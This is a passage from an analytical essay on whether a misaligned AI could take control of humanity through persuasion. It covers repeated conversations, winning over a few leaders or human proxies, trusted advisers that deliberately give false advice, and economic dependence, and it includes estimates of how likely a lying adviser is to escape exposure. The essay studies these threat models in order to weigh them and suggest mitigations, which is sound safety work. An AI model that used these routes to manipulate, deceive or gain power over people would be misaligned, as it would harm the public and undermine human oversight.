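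The calculation also assumes that every opponent talks to the AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. If only half of the opponents talked to the AI, even the 48 per cent conversion rate would bring total support to 32 per cent.

If the AI talked to people several times, we couldn't simply add up the effects of the conversations. The people who were easiest to persuade will already have changed their minds, and the AI will have used its best arguments on the rest. Between conversations, some of the effect fades and people hear other opinions. They may also get tired of the subject or start to suspect the AI has a motive for raising it.

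Suppose that support starts at 10 per cent, each conversation raises it by 20 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated gain survives each month. With one conversation a month, the gain just after each conversation would be 20 points, then 28, then about 31, and would level off at about 33, so total support would never exceed about 43 per cent. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, total support would level off at about 115 per cent, which is impossible, so the later conversations must work less well. If nothing faded but each conversation had half the effect of the one before, the gains would be 20, 10, 5 and so on. They would never add up to more than 40 points, so support would not reach a majority however many conversations the AI held.

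Repeated contact could also make later conversations more effective, if people came to like or trust the AI. *Tailored to you* describes a long trial by Kirk and colleagues in which a chatbot that behaved as if it wanted a relationship had some effect on users' attachment. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents records of 770 Italian adults who talked to an AI in four rounds. It cites earlier research suggesting that repeated conversations affect people's certainty in their beliefs and their view of the AI, to varying degrees. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by a fixed number is therefore unlikely to give the effect of a year's use.

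### Persuading a few people instead

An AI might not need majority support if it could influence the few people who make the most important decisions. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests the AI could start with the head of an AI company or help human proxies take over a country.

This makes several conditions easier to meet. An official who uses an AI at work already gives it access and attention, and the AI has to understand only that person's culture and temperament. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* notes that in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced plans to put leading AI models on all of the department's networks, classified and unclassified. The effect also may not have to last long if the official makes a decision that is hard to reverse.

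Controlling most of humanity this way would still be difficult, because no single person governs most of it. Suppose an AI had to persuade the leaders of the seven countries that together hold just over half of the world's people. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of persuading each leader, it would succeed with all seven less than 1 per cent of the time. Even with a 90 per cent chance, it would succeed 48 per cent of the time. It would then have to keep those leaders in office or persuade their successors.

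Leaders also need other people to carry out their orders. Voters might not notice public opinion shifting by a point a year, but ministers and generals would notice a president who suddenly abandoned a long-held policy. They might ask who had been advising the president and refuse to cooperate.

The head of an AI company could influence people in many countries at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. This would give them power even if everyone had equal access to the models. But competitors could offer models that argued for other positions, and governments could regulate or ban the company's products.

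A human proxy could do things that an AI cannot, such as standing for office or commanding an army. Backing many proxies would improve the odds that one succeeded, and the winner could then rule with salaries and police, as past dictators did. The AI would have to persuade only the proxy and perhaps the proxy's early supporters. But the proxy's government would control most of the population, so the AI would rule them only as long as the proxy kept following its advice.

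Finding suitable people could also be hard. The commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* who imagined a likeable AI bringing talented people together concedes that the young professionals it would need seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI. The commenter adds that most people who say they love a chatbot are older. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the people an AI can win over most easily may not be the ones it needs.

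### Advice that people have reason to trust

An AI that gave good advice might influence both leaders and the public without trying to win them over. Barnes described an assistant so reliable on matters its users could check that they also believed it on matters they could not, and let it filter much of the information they received. She gave a 30 per cent chance that, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, developers could build an assistant that had this effect on about half of its users. She gave only 15 per cent for an AI that could win the trust of half the people it talked to after someone had warned them that it might be lying, and she called both numbers "very made-up".

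*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people learn whether to trust an adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of their answers with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half of the time. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the AI that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, so people did not learn to prefer the reliable AI.

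A good record also made it easier for the AI to mislead people. In one experiment, the AI was right in four conversations with each of 24 participants, then argued for a false answer in a fifth. It moved them towards the false answer about as strongly as it moved people in general. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent.

People found these puzzles hard, averaging only 47 per cent accuracy in an earlier test. Little depended on the answers, so participants had good reason to accept help. A minister deciding whether to dismiss an old friend would probably be more careful. But feedback protected people from a bad adviser in the experiments, and the minister might wait years to find out whether the advice was right.

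Sometimes other people supply the feedback. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, partly because of evidence an AI had invented, including an earlier visit by the team to Britain. The police believed the AI, but outsiders could check the claim, and the local police chief resigned.

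Another commenter compares AI to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much and sometimes too little, but this has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expects similar problems with AI unless events become so complicated that leaders can no longer understand them, even with help from advisers who disagree with one another.

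The essay's author replied that a human adviser cannot advise many decision-makers at once, and that leaders have so far mostly judged for themselves whether advice is true. An AI could advise thousands of officials and also summarise the documents they would use to check its claims. The author suggested preventing copies of the AI in different departments from sharing a memory, and setting up rival AIs to catch each other's lies.

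The commenter accepted that leaders would be tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but objected to calling this persuasion. The commenter thought an essay about extremely persuasive AI should not rest on an argument that hardly requires the AI to be persuasive, and that the real problem would be how to build trustworthy advisers.

Persuasion experiments may be a poor measure of the danger because they test how well an AI argues, and someone who relies on a trusted adviser may never ask for an argument. An honest AI with a mistaken theory of economics could also mislead a government without meaning to. But a trusted adviser that deliberately gave false advice would be manipulating people, and they would not be protected by the AI's limited persuasive skill.

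Such an adviser would face a different limit, because it would have to remain useful and avoid exposure. If each false claim had an independent 2 per cent chance of coming to light, an adviser that made 100 of them would have about a 13 per cent chance of escaping exposure. It could improve its odds by lying only about a few important decisions, but controlling most of humanity would probably take many more lies.

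### Dependence without belief

An AI may also influence people through exchange rather than persuasion, so that they do what it recommends without believing anything it tells them. A farmer might, for example, get loans, order seed and sell crops through a single AI service. If the service offers cheaper loans to farmers who grow maize, he will probably grow maize, even if he thinks it is a mistake.

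This kind of influence could spread much further than persuasion, because it works even on people who dislike or distrust the AI. It depends mainly on market share. The farmer could ignore the service if a competitor offered him the same loan without conditions, and a government could require the service to treat all its customers equally. Neither remedy would require anyone to argue better than the AI.

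Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is when people can no longer prevent an AI takeover, not when the takeover happens, and that people might lose control gradually over several years. Economic dependence fits this gradual loss of control well, since no single firm's decision to rely on AI looks like a surrender of power.

The AI would depend on people too. In the discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asked what an AI that was superb at persuasion but could not run a civilisation without humans would do with its power. Another answered that it would first encourage people to build robots that could do their work. Clark reports two forecasts of when AI might be able to maintain and expand its own infrastructure without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, thinks this could happen within ten years, while the journalist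 Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. Until it happens, the AI will need people to run its power stations and repair its data centres, and those people could refuse.
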